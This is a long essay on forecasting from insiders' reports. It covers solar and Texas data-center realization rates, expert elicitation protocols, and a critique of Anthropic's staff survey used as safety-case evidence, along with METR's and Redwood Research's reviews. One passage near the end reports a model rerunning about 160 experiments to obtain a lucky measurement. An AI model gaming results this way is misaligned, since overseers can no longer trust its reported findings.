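| Construction | 3.0 | 55% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Permitting | 2.0 | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Planning | 2.0 | 3% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Total | 8.0 | | | 3.83 |

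The forecast also needs a range, which will be much too narrow if the forecaster treats the projects as independent. For example, a forecast might cover 20 sites of 0.2 GW, each with a 75% chance of opening in time. If the sites are independent, the 90% range is 12 to 18 sites opening, or 2.4 to 3.6 GW. If there is instead a one-in-four chance of a transformer shortage that would cut each site's chance from 85% to 45%, each site's overall chance is still 75% and the expected total is still 3 GW. But the 90% range is now 7 to 19 sites, or 1.4 to 3.8 GW, with most of the extra width at the bottom. For more complicated projects, a forecaster can simulate the range by drawing the shared events first, then each site's outcome given those events, and repeating this a few thousand times.

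### Solar plants in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs a survey that suits this method well. According to EIA's *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025), developers first report a planned opening date in an annual survey. Starting 12 months before that date, they update the schedule every month and say whether the project is in planning, permitting, construction or testing. In January 2024, developers planned to open more than 36 GW of large solar plants that year. They opened 31 GW, a realization rate of about 86%.

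Most of the shortfall probably came from plants that opened a little late. Much of the delayed capacity is in late construction or testing, where delays typically last only a month or two. Many plants are due near the end of the year, so even a short delay moves them into the next. Developers cancel less than 1% of planned solar capacity in a typical month, though that could add up to as much as 11% over a year.

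One year of data is weak evidence for a realization rate. PV Tech's *EIA* (2026), a trade article about the agency's outlook, gives figures for 2025, when EIA expected 32.5 GW and developers built 27.2 GW, or 84%. That is close to the 2024 rate, even though many in the industry blamed federal policy for a difficult 2025. The second year also allows a small test of the method, because someone in early 2025 could have multiplied that year's plans by the 2024 rate.

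| Forecast for 2025 | GW | Error (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' plans as reported | 32.5 | +5.3 |
| Same as 2024 | 30.8 | +3.6 |
| Developers' plans × 86% | 28.0 | +0.8 |
| Outcome | 27.2 | |

The uncorrected plans were less accurate than assuming no change, and the corrected plans were much more accurate than either. This is consistent with developers being well informed but steadily too optimistic.

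Developers planned 43.4 GW for 2026. Multiplying by 86% gives 37.4 GW and multiplying by 84% gives 36.3 GW, so the corrected forecast is about 37 GW. A trend baseline gives 27.2 GW if 2026 repeats 2025, or 24 GW if the decline continues at the same rate. These forecasts are far enough apart that the full-year total will be a good test, and anything above about 32 GW will be closer to the corrected plans than to a repeat of 2025.

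Some evidence suggests the result will be below 37 GW. In the autumn of 2025, EIA counted only 32 GW planned for the 12 months to September 2026. At least 11 of the 43.4 GW must therefore be plants due in the last quarter of 2026 or plants that developers added or rescheduled after that count. If most of these plants are due in the last quarter, a delay of a month or two would push many into 2027.

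The realization rate also depends on when in the year the forecaster asks. By the middle of 2025, developers had brought 12 GW online and planned another 21 GW by December, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025). The final total was 27.2 GW, so only about 15 of those 21 GW, or 72%, came online that year. A forecaster who applied the 86% rate from January 2024 to the remaining plans would have predicted 30 GW for the year, nearly 3 GW too many. The developers' projected total was no more accurate by midyear, having risen from 32.5 to 33 GW.

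### Texas utilities report enough demand to quadruple the grid's record

Reports on future electricity use in Texas contain much less information. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state and has to forecast *peak demand*, the most power its customers will draw at one time. In February 2026, ERCOT (2026) asked every utility to list the large new customers it expected. Each utility had to attach a notarized statement that its large loads (75 MW or more) met the conditions for inclusion.

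ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) reports that the resulting preliminary forecast put peak demand at 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032, compared with a record at the time of 85,508 MW. Texas Scorecard reports that ordinary growth and customers already connected account for only 100 to 110 GW of the forecast. Most of the rest is data centers, which would draw 228 GW by 2032, not counting cryptocurrency mines. Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, said the company believed the forecast was too high.

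The summer of 2026 provided an early check on the utilities' reports, which implied a peak of about 112,000 MW. ERCOT's own staff expected 90,500 to 98,000 MW, according to Utility Dive. Demand reached 91,308 MW on July 22 (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). It set another record in August, but to match the reports it would have had to rise almost 21 GW from its July level in a few weeks.

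Sorting the requests by stage shows why the total is so unrealistic. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's figures for April 2026:

| Stage | Requests (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
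| Operating | 5.9 | 1% |

EIA's count of solar plants for the coming year includes only projects scheduled less than 12 months out. ERCOT's queue extends to 2033, and nearly three-quarters of it has not reached the engineering study stage.

### Duplicate requests

A company that wants one 500 MW data center may ask three utilities for a connection and build wherever it can get power first. Each utility can truthfully report 500 MW in a notarized statement, and the state total still rises by 1,500 MW. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, which summarizes a Latitude Media report, says many requests appear to be "phantom" ones from big cloud companies comparing sites. The queue was 226 GW at that time (December 2025), and *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) put it at 474 GW by June 2026.

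Forecasters can easily make the mistake of correcting for duplicate requests twice. Suppose developers have always filed three requests for every site they built. Their historical realization rate is 33%, which already accounts for the duplicates. A forecaster who removes the duplicates and then applies that rate will forecast only a third of the correct amount. The opposite mistake is to keep using 33% after developers have started filing five requests per site, which makes the forecast too high.

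### ERCOT's discounts from 2025

ERCOT had corrected the utilities' reports before, in ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025). It divided future customers into those with a signed agreement and a financial commitment, called contracts, and those without a signed agreement, for which an officer of the utility vouched in a letter. It then made three adjustments based on recent projects:

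- It moved every opening date back by 180 days, the average delay among projects due to open from 2022 to 2024.
- It cut data centers to 49.8% of the power they had requested, because the average site from those years drew only that much at its peak.
- It cut projects backed only by an officer's letter to 55.4%, the share of such projects due in 2024 that had started taking power.

A 1,000 MW data center due in January 2027 and backed only by a letter would count in the forecast as 1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554, or 276 MW, starting in July. With a contract, it would count as 498 MW.

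Each adjustment has a weakness. The 55.4% comes from a single year and, like Sightline's delay rate, is a share of projects rather than of capacity. ERCOT measured the 49.8% soon after many sites had opened, and data centers often take years to fill with equipment, so it may be too low for forecasts several years ahead. Contracts got no reduction for the chance that the customer would never build. Still, the 49.8% is fairly close to a later measurement of actual use. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) found that large customers with approval for 8,926 MW drew at most 3,966 MW, or 44%, although some of them had not yet started operating.

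### Deposits, disclosures and the regulators' choice

In May 2026 ERCOT offered the Public Utility Commission of Texas two ways to correct the new forecast. The first was a historical realization rate. ERCOT would take the data centers and cryptocurrency mines that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to start by March 1, 2026, and calculate how many had done so. The second was to count projects according to how they fared in Batch Zero, a new one-time study of all large connection requests that met certain conditions.

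Batch Zero sorts requests into three groups. *Base load* projects are mature and will get all the power they asked for. *Studied load* projects will get a share that ERCOT still has to work out. The remaining requests have to wait for a later study. For a project that isn't yet connected to be included, its developer generally has to show that it controls the site and post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. Depending on how they qualify, base load projects may also need binding construction contracts, orders for slow-to-deliver equipment and a confirmed customer.

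Developers must also disclose "substantially similar" requests they have made elsewhere, as ERCOT (2026) explained to the commission in August. This lets ERCOT find duplicates that no single utility could see. Duplicates also tie up more money in security, $75 million for three 500 MW requests instead of $25 million for one. A developer who fears a long delay might still pay to keep a second site in reserve. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that a delay to 49.8 GW of Texas projects could cost them up to $15 billion, or about $300,000 per megawatt, six times the security (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

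The conditions removed more than half of the queue. Vegas reported in late July that 294 GW lacked a qualifying study or a model of how the site would behave on the grid. Of the roughly 205 GW left, about 65 GW qualified as base load, 114 GW would need further study, and ERCOT had not yet classified 25 GW.

On June 18 the commission chose Batch Zero's base load as the basis for the forecast, as ERCOT had recommended. According to ERCOT (2026), commissioners said this would ground planning in actual numbers. There is a good case for this choice, because the historical rate would have come from projects due within about a year of being reported, which is a poor guide to projects due in 2032. Batch Zero also uses up-to-date evidence about each project and leads directly to a plan for new power lines.

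However, nobody yet knows what share of Batch Zero's base load will open on time. The commission's approach gives no probability and leaves out studied load, some of which will surely be built. The two proposals would work better together. ERCOT could use Batch Zero to sort the projects by stage, then apply a separate realization rate to each group as results come in.

A rough calculation suggests that the two methods may give similar results. Applying both of the 2025 discounts to the 228 GW of reported data centers leaves 63 GW, close to the 65 GW of base load. Adding either figure to the 100 to 110 GW from other sources gives a 2032 peak of roughly 165 to 175 GW, and Cobler reports that Vegas told state senators to expect about 175 GW. The agreement is partly luck: if all the data centers had contracts, the 2025 discounts would leave 114 GW, and if base load sites draw only half of what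 they request, the 65 GW falls to about 32 GW. A later article, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026), gives ERCOT's long-term forecast as only 154 GW, and not until 2035.

Extrapolating past demand growth is no better a guide here than the utilities' reports, which include several times more data centers than anyone will build. Record demand grew about 2.2% a year between August 2023 and July 2026, and at that rate it would reach only 104 GW in 2032. That projection largely leaves out data centers already under construction.

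### How late data centers open

ERCOT's average delay of 180 days is some of the strongest evidence on how late large sites open, because the grid operator knows when each site got power and doesn't have to rely on announcements. The average covers factories and other large customers as well as data centers. It probably understates delays because it can't include projects that never open.

ERCOT's average delay of 180 days is hard to reconcile with Sightline's finding that 26% of data center projects due in 2025 ran late. If the rest were on time, the late projects would have to be almost two years late on average to produce a 180-day average overall. The two sources cover different years and kinds of project, and they may also measure delay from different dates. ERCOT measures from the date the developer originally requested. A project that postpones its opening twice and then meets the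 third date is very late by ERCOT's measure, but may count as on time in a list that uses the latest announced date. Forecasters should therefore measure past delays from the same kind of date, original or latest announced, as the dates they are correcting.

The forecast also depends on how delays are spread around their average. If every site opens exactly 180 days late, a site due on June 30 will open just before the end of the year. If delays instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, with many short delays and a few very long ones, that site has about a 64% chance of opening by then. For a site due on September 30, the chance is zero in the first case and about 40% in the second.

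Satellite images and building permits can show progress before a site opens, which helps sort projects by stage. But they show when a building is finished better than when it gets power. In August 2026, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Texas had completed every step of ERCOT's process except its final approval to connect, and some of them may have looked ready to open in satellite images.

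### When past realization rates stop applying

Those 17 sites, which expect to draw up to 6,608 MW within five years, were as close to certain as any in the queue. Then, on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving large ones. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that none would get approval until after the November elections. The realization rate at this last stage was therefore no longer useful for forecasting autumn 2026. Because the order affected every site at once, including more sites would not have made the forecast more reliable.

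The audit delayed the corrected forecast as well. According to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a client note from the law firm Baker Botts, ERCOT issued provisional Batch Zero classifications on September 3, and its report on the audit is due on December 10. In a preliminary submission for a national reliability assessment, ERCOT (2026) used the large-customer figures from its 2025 forecast as a placeholder, so the historical discounts stayed in use for at least a while after the decision to replace them.

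A change in who files requests can also make an old rate wrong. The queue more than doubled between December 2025 and June 2026, and if the newcomers are less serious than earlier applicants, the 55.4% rate is too high for them. The rate is probably too low for projects that have since posted security and signed construction contracts. Forecasters should calculate a new rate for each group, even if they have very few cases at first.

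Shortages cause a different problem because they make projects compete with one another. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of the new large customers seeking connections in Texas won't have matching power generation by 2030. Gas turbines are scarce, and new plants take years to develop. A site that gets a turbine may leave another without one, so a completion rate from when turbines were plentiful will be too high for the group as a whole. A simple safeguard is to make a second forecast from the supply of power and equipment and use the lower total.

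The solar forecast for 2026 could run into a similar limit. Building 37 GW would beat the record year by about 20%, and both realization rates come from years when developers planned much less. Signs of a shortfall would probably appear in EIA's monthly updates before the annual total. In the third quarter of 2025, projects with about 20% of planned capacity reported a delay, down from 25% a year earlier. A jump well above those levels would be a good reason to lower the forecast.

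After a sudden rule change, there may be no useful record, and the people handling the cases may have the best information. By August 20, ERCOT's engineers had reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit for Batch Zero, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time. Developers had 24 days to fix any faults or lose their place. Because this step was new, no past realization rate covered it, but the engineers reviewing the models could have given a reasonable estimate of how many developers would keep their place.

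## How to run the elicitation, from the question to the recorded answer

If someone had asked ERCOT's engineers "Will most developers fix their models in time?", they would probably have said "yes", and nobody could have scored the answer because "most" might mean 51% or 90%. An engineer who answers in a meeting may also repeat the department head's view. Most steps of a structured elicitation guard against such mistakes. They aren't difficult, but they take time, so organizers often skip some. Anthropic skipped some in a survey of 16 staff, published in February 2026, that became its main evidence on a safety question.

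### Choosing respondents and writing the question

Suppose a cloud company wants to forecast how much power its new data center campus will draw in June 2027. The organizer first lists what could decide the outcome: how fast contractors finish the three halls, when the utility supplies power, whether the chips arrive, and how long a new hall takes to reach full load. The organizer then looks for someone who can observe each item directly. These might be the site manager, a planner at the utility, a chip buyer, and an engineer who started up the company's last two campuses. A vice president who reads all their reports would add no new observations. Team members' overconfident bets at Google suggest that a panel also needs somebody from outside the project team. The engineer fills that role, despite knowing less about this site than the site manager does.

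The question needs a quantity, a date and a source that will settle it. "Will the campus be running by summer?" has none of these. A better version is "What will be the campus's highest hourly power draw in June 2027, in megawatts, according to its own meters?" The organizer also decides beforehand how to settle the question if plans change, for instance that power from temporary generators is included and that a canceled campus counts as zero megawatts. It helps to ask two colleagues who won't take part to explain the question back in their own words.

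### Training and ranges

Few engineers have had a probability forecast scored, so a session usually starts with practice. The organizer might pick ten of the company's past projects and ask for a 90% range on how late each one opened. Someone whose ranges contain only five of the ten outcomes learns that the ranges are too narrow. The practice also reminds people of past delays just before they forecast, which can reduce the planning fallacy. The Good Judgment Project found that about an hour of training made its volunteers roughly 10% more accurate, though they were forecasting world politics.

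Organizers then ask for the extremes before the central value. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, and the range they add afterward comes out too narrow. The IDEA protocol, which ecologists developed for environmental forecasts, uses four steps:

1. What is the lowest the figure could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best estimate?
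4. How confident are you that the true figure lies between your lowest and highest values?

Say the site manager answers 250, 600 and 450 megawatts (MW), with 70% confidence. The organizer has to convert everyone's range to the same confidence level before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side in proportion, here by 90/70:

lower end = 450 − (450 − 250) × 90/70 ≈ 193 MW
upper end = 450 + (600 − 450) × 90/70 ≈ 643 MW

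This scaling is crude. If the manager's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the factor should be 1.59 instead of 1.29, and the 90% range runs from about 130 to 690 MW. Organizers who plan to score the ranges could avoid the problem by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles directly, but many people find those probabilities hard to judge.

### Sharing reasons and revising

Everyone gives these answers privately. The organizer then shows the group all the answers without names and asks for the reasons behind the highest and lowest, but doesn't ask the group to agree. Afterward each person answers again, also privately.

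| Respondent | First estimate (MW) | Main reason | Revised estimate (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | 450 | Two halls finished, the third on schedule | 380 |
| Utility planner | 300 | The second transformer won't arrive until August | 300 |
| Chip buyer | 520 | Chips for all three halls arrive by April | 330 |
| Engineer from other campuses | 350 | The last two sites took months to reach full load | 310 |

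The first estimates average 405 MW, but only the planner knew that a single transformer would limit the grid supply to 300 MW. Averaging can cancel out random errors, but it can't give one person's decisive fact enough weight, so the group has to hear that fact before revising their estimates. The site manager knew about temporary gas turbines and so stayed above 300 MW. The revised estimates average 330 MW.

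This is a stronger reason for discussion among insiders than among subject experts, who have mostly read the same papers. The risk is that people will change their answers because a speaker sounds confident, rather than because they learned a new fact. An organizer can check for this by asking anyone who changes their answer a lot to write down why. If several people write "the manager seemed sure", their first answers are probably better. The organizer should therefore keep the answers from both rounds, along with the exact wording, the date and the reasons. If someone later corrects an answer, the organizer should keep the original with the correction.

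### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The session above mostly follows IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* sets out the same order: private estimates, feedback, a facilitated discussion, second anonymous estimates, then pooling. Delphi, the older method from RAND, has no live discussion. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies most on discussion, because its facilitator asks the group to agree on one distribution. To keep this from becoming a negotiation, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion.

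| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Throughout | Private first judgments, then an open meeting | Both sets of estimates |
| Discussion | Written summaries between rounds | Live, with a trained facilitator | Live or online, with a facilitator |
| Final pooling | Median or average of the last round | One distribution agreed by the group | Average of the revised estimates, sometimes weighted by past accuracy |

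In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared these three methods and two others for health care decisions, where no prescriptive guidance existed. The choice often depends on money. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) write that most practitioners try to balance best practice against practical constraints. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator, which is one reason IDEA's developers designed it to work on a small budget.

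IDEA seems the best default for insiders at a single company. SHELF requires the group to agree on a distribution, so somebody has to give way, and a junior engineer will usually give way to a director. Delphi suits insiders at rival companies, who can't discuss their reasons openly. Anonymity is weaker than it looks in all three methods because a reason can identify its author, as in the example, where only one person could have known about the transformer.

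There is some direct evidence that the full procedure improves forecasts. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups and asked them remotely about 14 future events there. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and both improved in the second round, partly because the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. But every group had a discussion, so we can't separate its effect from the effect of thinking again. The Good Judgment Project did compare teams with people working alone, and the teams, who shared information and reasons, forecast better.

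### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company's safety policy requires a written case that the risks of any such model are under control. Anthropic had relied on automated tests to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, therefore bases the judgment "primarily" on a staff survey.

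Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better tools could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (an L4 within the company) within three months. This survey deliberately included infrastructure staff and members of general research channels, whereas earlier ones had focused on the heaviest users. Broadening the sample was sensible because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it also brought in people with less experience of the model.

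Eleven respondents answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

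Anthropic admitted that this case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote the extra safety report anyway. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, again states that no participant thought the model met the threshold, and it rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

### What METR's review found

METR had access to the survey questions and some unpublished material, and it published its verdict in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey and rates how serious each one is:

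| Fault | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| People tend to misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Title and framing could have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who implied higher risk | Minor |
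| There were only 16 respondents | Minor |

The lowest answer option loses the most information. If all 16 respondents had chosen it, they might all have believed the chance was 1%, or they might all have believed it was 45%. The recorded answers would be the same in both cases, so no later analysis could distinguish them.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic told staff in the opening that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, and the heading over the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could easily tell which answer the company expected and which would be more convenient. METR concedes that stating a survey's purpose isn't improper in itself. Nobody knows how much the framing changed the answers, because Anthropic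 didn't give part of the sample a neutral version.

The follow-up seems more than "minor", since it turned five positive answers into none. Contacting people who appear to have misread a question is reasonable, but contacting only those on one side can only move the count in one direction. Suppose 20 of 100 employees really think replacement is likely, and a quarter of each camp misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 15 believers and 20 mistaken doubters answer "likely", for a total of 35. Following up with those 35 removes the 20 mistakes but misses the five believers who mistakenly answered "unlikely". The final count is 15, which is too low but closer to the true 20 than 35 was. Anthropic's corrected figure may well have been nearer the truth than the raw one for the same reason. Following up with everybody would have been better than following up with one side or not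 at all, and with 16 people it would have taken little effort. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported the answer as a negative. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR left this fault out of an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

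If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "unlikely", as many as 17% of all staff could still disagree, because a sample of 16 from a group with that many dissenters would miss all of them about one time in 20. If 130 employees all gave that answer, the limit would be about 2%. A larger sample therefore gives a better estimate of what staff believe, but it wouldn't help much if they all overrate or underrate the model for the same reason. METR thinks such a shared error is quite possible, because programmers in its trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

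METR still agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Most of that evidence didn't exist in February. By May the three months were also nearly over, and the eleven who first answered "unlikely" appear to have been right, although we can learn almost nothing about their calibration from one correct answer with a range of 0 to 50%.

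### A better version of the question

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a record of how much access each person had to the model, and either an option such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage. A version that follows this advice might read:

> Forecasts about Claude Opus 4.6
>
> On May 5, 2026, we will randomly draw 20 recent projects assigned to L4 researchers and give them to Opus 4.6 with the best tools available that day. Three senior researchers will judge the results without seeing your answers.
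>
> 1. How many of the 20 will they accept as good L4 work? Give the lowest plausible number, the highest, your best estimate, and your confidence in that range.
> 2. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they will accept at least 18?
> 3. How many hours have you used Opus 4.6, and which version?
> 4. What is the main reason for your answer?

The test on May 5 goes beyond METR's advice. Without it, the question might never resolve, because "could be made into a replacement" can't be settled unless somebody tries to build the tools. The test would take several days of senior researchers' time, which seems modest for a question that a safety decision depends on. The pass mark of 18 is arbitrary, and a fairer one would be whatever a typical new L4 achieves on the same projects.

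Asking for both a range and a probability gives the organizer a fair way to choose whom to follow up with. If someone is 90% sure that the number will be between 3 and 14 but also gives a 30% chance that it will be 18 or more, the answers conflict. The organizer can write down beforehand that anyone whose answers conflict will get a follow-up, and apply that rule to everyone, including people whose answers imply that the model is weak.

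### What Anthropic changed afterward

Anthropic published its next survey, of 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, before METR's review came out, though METR had sent a draft list of disagreements in March. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't contact respondents afterward and published their answers unchanged, which is an improvement. But it added that the numbers would probably go down after "a clarifying dialogue", so readers still had to decide how far to trust the answers.

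The raw results barely changed between the two surveys, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people (31%) gave a positive answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview. The samples are tiny, so this may be chance. It could also mean that the first answers were largely misreadings, as Anthropic believed, or that staff expect more of an entry-level researcher as the models improve. A fixed test like the one above would distinguish between these explanations.

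Anthropic also gave the survey less weight. It based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on the judgment of the executive in charge of its safety policy, who talked to employees and watched how they used the model. It supported this judgment with examples of the model's mistakes, including a session in which the model ran about 160 more experiments on the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. Later it published a longer staff survey about Mythos in the document for another model, Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted an "extreme gap" in that survey between the answers for "already here" and for "likely within" three months.

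By August, Anthropic had a test to go with staff opinion. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes CoBench, which gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and checks whether it finds the cause. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A score with a threshold is much easier to check than an opinion about a drop-in replacement, though finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. According to the same report, a fair number of engineers now thought the company could replace junior staff within several months. Anthropic also concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

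### Speed and value in METR's survey of technical workers

Even a question with a date, a free choice of percentage and a neutral title can produce misleading answers if people understand its main term differently. The effect can be large. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, in one questionnaire, how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

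Since the same people answered all four questions, the gap can't be due to differences between respondents. METR's main explanation is that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes cheap but that don't matter much. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's work would then have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

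without AI, which is a speed gain of 3.9 times. But without AI the researcher wouldn't have built the website. If it is worth as much as one ordinary day's work, the week produced 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 times the usual value.

The answers to the three value questions also didn't relate to each other as METR expected. One question asked how many months it would have taken to produce last month's value without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value would have remained. METR meant the answers to be reciprocals, so that a person who answered "two months" would also answer "one half", but they differed noticeably. The third question asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire. METR expected higher numbers for this question, because four people rarely get as much done as one person working four times as fast, but the answers weren't clearly higher.

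METR removed only ten of 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, so most people were reasonably consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply.

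Anthropic's figures for its own staff vary in the same way:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 technical staff, not chosen as heavy users | 2 times (median) |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 times (median) |

This series can't be reliably extended because the questions changed along with the models. In 2025 Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to choose from bands such as "20-40% more done in the same time", and Anthropic reported a 50% gain from their answers. The Mythos poll asked about output compared with having no AI. The better models probably explain part of the increase, but readers can't tell how much from the published figures.

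### Redwood Research's objection to the fourfold gain

When Anthropic first published the figure of 4 times, it didn't explain what the question had been. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the number could mean very different things:

- Anthropic would be equally productive if its staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.
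- It would be equally productive with no AI and four times as many staff of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

METR's respondents gave a figure of 3 times for a speed measure close to the last of these. Redwood Research is mainly interested in the first, which is a much stronger claim. It guessed about 1.55 times for Anthropic and thought that well-informed staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

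The difference matters for forecasts because faster staff still have to share the same computers. Redwood Research estimates the pace of research as

(staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If staff work only 1.55 times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.18 times as fast. Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so the company is near the threshold under the fourfold reading and far below it under the other. If Redwood Research believed the fourfold reading, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4.

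Redwood Research acknowledges that these results depend heavily on the exponent, and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff speed. At those values, a fourfold gain makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, so forecasters could agree perfectly on what "4 times" means and still not know whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 40-fold gain would make progress more than five times as fast, so the two organizations are either using very different models or measuring different things.

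Anthropic later described the question, which eased part of the dispute. Staff had compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That wording should exclude the website in the example above. METR had guessed that respondents were including such tasks, and some may have done so despite the wording. Anthropic accepts that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and expects the true gain was somewhat lower than 4 times.

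METR's survey allows a rough correction. If a threefold gain in speed corresponds to a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value, a fourfold gain in speed would proportionally correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times in value. This may correct too much, since Anthropic's wording already excludes some low-value work, or too little, since METR suspects that people overstate value as well. Either way, Redwood Research was right that the published figure should not have been read as staff doing everything four times as fast, though its own guess of 1.55 is not based on a survey and may be too low. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by the autumn. If AI assistance explained all of that, Redwood Research's formula implies that staff were working about 5 times as fast, though METR's range is wide enough to allow anything from 2 to 12 times.

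Redwood Research and METR disagree somewhat about whom to ask next. METR wants larger samples, and suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, because they may judge it less personally. Redwood Research would prefer a few employees who understand exactly what each definition means, even if they don't represent the whole staff. Redwood Research's preference seems better for a forecast, because averaging a hundred answers to slightly different questions doesn't answer the intended one. Redwood Research would also like an outside organization to run the survey at every major AI company with the same wording, which would at least make the companies' figures comparable.

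## How several insiders' answers are weighted and combined with a trend

With equal weights, the average of the four revised estimates for the cloud company's campus was 330 MW. An organizer could instead give more weight to people with better records, or to people who know something the others don't, and then combine the result with the published trend. To do this well, the organizer has to know how large people's errors usually are and how much of the error they share, but there is often little evidence on either.

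### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If one insider's forecast is 40 MW too high and another's is 30 MW too low, their average is only 5 MW too high. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that a group's equally weighted average is often at least as accurate as its median member, and that expanding a group beyond about 5 to 12 people adds little. A single member sometimes beats the average, but age and experience rarely identify that person in advance. Colleagues can't identify that person either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which colleagues' rankings matched experience and publications but not accuracy.

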